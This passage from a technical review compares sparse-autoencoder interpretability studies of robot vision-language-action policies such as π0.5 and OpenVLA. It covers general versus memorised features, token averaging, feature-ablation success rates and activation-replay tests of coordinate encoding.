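The DROID classifier has different coefficients, so a feature with the same four statistics as feature 1939 would get a probability of 0.64 and count as general. Some of the gap between 2.6% and 10.8% may therefore come from the classifiers rather than the policies. Swann and colleagues put more weight on the comparison between datasets than on the absolute percentages, but the difference between classifiers makes that comparison less reliable too. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) has since reused the four statistics, with three others, to compare features across several kinds of robot policy.

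Two of the general features look relational. Feature 128 is active when the hand is above the object it is about to grasp. Feature 1902 is active while the robot carries an object, and more strongly near the destination. When Swann and colleagues strengthened feature 128 in three tasks, the robot hovered over the target object instead of picking it up. Strengthening feature 1902 made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, which was a plate in two tasks and a basket in the third.

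The edit added the same vector in every task, so it is unlikely to have specified one fixed place. The policy must have got the location of the plate or basket from elsewhere. The features seem to encode a stage of the task, such as "above the object" or "carrying", but not the object's location. Many other features with clear activity patterns had weak or unpredictable effects when Swann and colleagues steered with them.

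### What averaging the tokens removes

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the low share of general features results from Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged the activations of all tokens into one vector per time step before training the autoencoder. A token here is an image patch, a piece of text or, in some layers, part of an action. MIND treats each token separately.

π0.5's language model has 768 image tokens and a few dozen others, so averaging over all tokens reduces a signal carried by only one of them to about one eight-hundredth of its strength. On a physical robot, MIND found features for 11 states only at the last token of the instruction, and averaging would have almost erased them.

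Averaging over patches can also remove information about position. If a basket produces the same activation whichever patch it appears in, moving it from the left of the image to the right leaves the average unchanged. The autoencoder can then learn that a basket is present, but not where it is.

However, Ahmed and colleagues did not compare averaged and separate tokens with everything else held constant. They used larger dictionaries, looked at different layers, and defined a useful feature differently. Swann and colleagues also tried keeping the text tokens separate while averaging the image tokens for each camera. They found the results promising, but the features were generally harder to interpret.

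The two counts are also similar. In each OpenVLA dictionary, between 28 and 59 of the 16,384 features had names for states or upcoming actions that still held in new layouts. That is at most 0.4%, about the same as the share that Swann and colleagues called general. MIND's count leaves out features for objects in image patches, and an unnamed feature may track something missing from MIND's list. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the remaining features, which Swann and colleagues call memorised and MIND's rule does not classify.

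In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) isolated the effect of averaging tokens. They replaced activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction while the policy ran. In π0.5's action expert, the mean success rate was 81.3% with separate tokens and 3.3% with averaged ones. Averaging made little difference in the SmolVLA policy, but it raised success from 50.6% to 80.4% in X-VLA.

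These results show that averaging can discard information π0.5 needs, but they don't show that it makes features look memorised. How the reconstruction enters the network also matters. In OpenVLA-OFT, the collapse with averaged tokens disappeared when the researchers added the reconstruction as a correction instead of replacing the whole activation with it.

### Removing features

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* chose features by ranking how sharply their activity changed at key moments in the path of the robot's hand. It first grouped similar moments within each task, using camera images, the robot's state and how far the task had progressed. Because the grouping also used the hand's position, a highly ranked feature could track a place, a stage of the task or a coming action.

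They set the top features to zero one at a time and averaged the resulting success rates:

| Part of the policy | No edit | Features that change at events | Features most active overall | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 language model, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 5 | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 73.0% |
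| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

The result is clearest in OpenVLA, where the timing of a feature's activity identified influential features much better than its average activity did. In the action expert, removing almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working, so the effect there is not specific to events.

The features selected for one task reduced success on other tasks by nearly as much. The influential features therefore seem to be shared across tasks, which does not fit well with a policy made up mostly of memorised episodes. However, broad damage to the policy could produce the same pattern.

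Smaller edits had more specific effects. Amplifying one feature in the action expert by 50% made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher, and it still completed all 20 trials. Editing a second feature, which the researchers had picked at random, still raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres. Neither result shows whether the feature encodes height above the table, height in the robot's frame or upward movement.

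Grant and colleagues removed single features associated with concepts such as "open" or "bowl". This had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of concept-task pairs, depending on the policy. In one set of π0.5 tasks, removing features chosen for their link to a concept left success at 93%. Removing features chosen for their correlation with movement commands lowered success by 14 percentage points.

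The policy may hold several copies of a concept, so that removing one makes no difference, which is the explanation Grant and colleagues favour. Another possible explanation is that the features do not encode the concepts they are named after. In one group of ten tasks, the top feature for each listed action perfectly separated the tasks involving that action from the rest. But the action "interact" occurred in only one task, so a feature that responded to that task's scene would have separated the tasks equally well.

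Another experiment supports the idea that features work together. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler, then added to the model's activations the average difference between its activations under the real instruction and under the filler. Doing this at layer 5 of the language model restored the chosen task in 74 of 150 episodes. Building the difference from only 32 autoencoder features restored it in 64.

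They also trained linear probes to predict each component of the movement command, with an R² of 97% to 98%. When they erased the probes' directions, the robot failed its tasks, so the policy depends on something in those directions. It does not depend on many of the features with concept names. The failure is not surprising, since erasing directions that predict the command well is likely to remove part of the command itself. It also does not show whether the policy computes the command from absolute positions or from the displacement to the object.

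### Replaying another task's activations

Grant and colleagues use a different experiment to argue that these policies store movements in absolute workspace coordinates. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them step by step while the robot faced a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements resembled those of the recorded task more than those of the task it had been given. In a test with a real arm, they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres, and the arm still went to the recorded location in all 50 trials.

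This is weaker evidence for absolute coordinates than it seems. The researchers overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers for every action token at every time step. After that, almost nothing about the current scene could affect the commands, so the arm was almost bound to repeat the recorded ones.

In simulation, π0.5's commands are changes in the hand's position. If the hand starts at x = 0 cm and the recorded commands move it 30 cm to the right, it ends at x = 30 cm whether the activations encode "go to 30" or "move 30 to the right". Starting the hand somewhere else would distinguish the two, as in the test suggested for MolmoBot. Grant and colleagues note that coordinates relative to the scene could also explain their results, and that they did not test this by moving the whole simulated world.

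Without inserted activations, the policy handles moved objects well in some tests and poorly in others. On the real arm, it went to the moved object, so it was using the object's current location. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which changing the positions of objects cut π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. But when Ahmed and colleagues shifted objects by up to 12 or 13 centimetres, the same kind of policy still succeeded in 280 of its first 400 attempts. A policy that only replayed fixed coordinates would have missed many of those objects.
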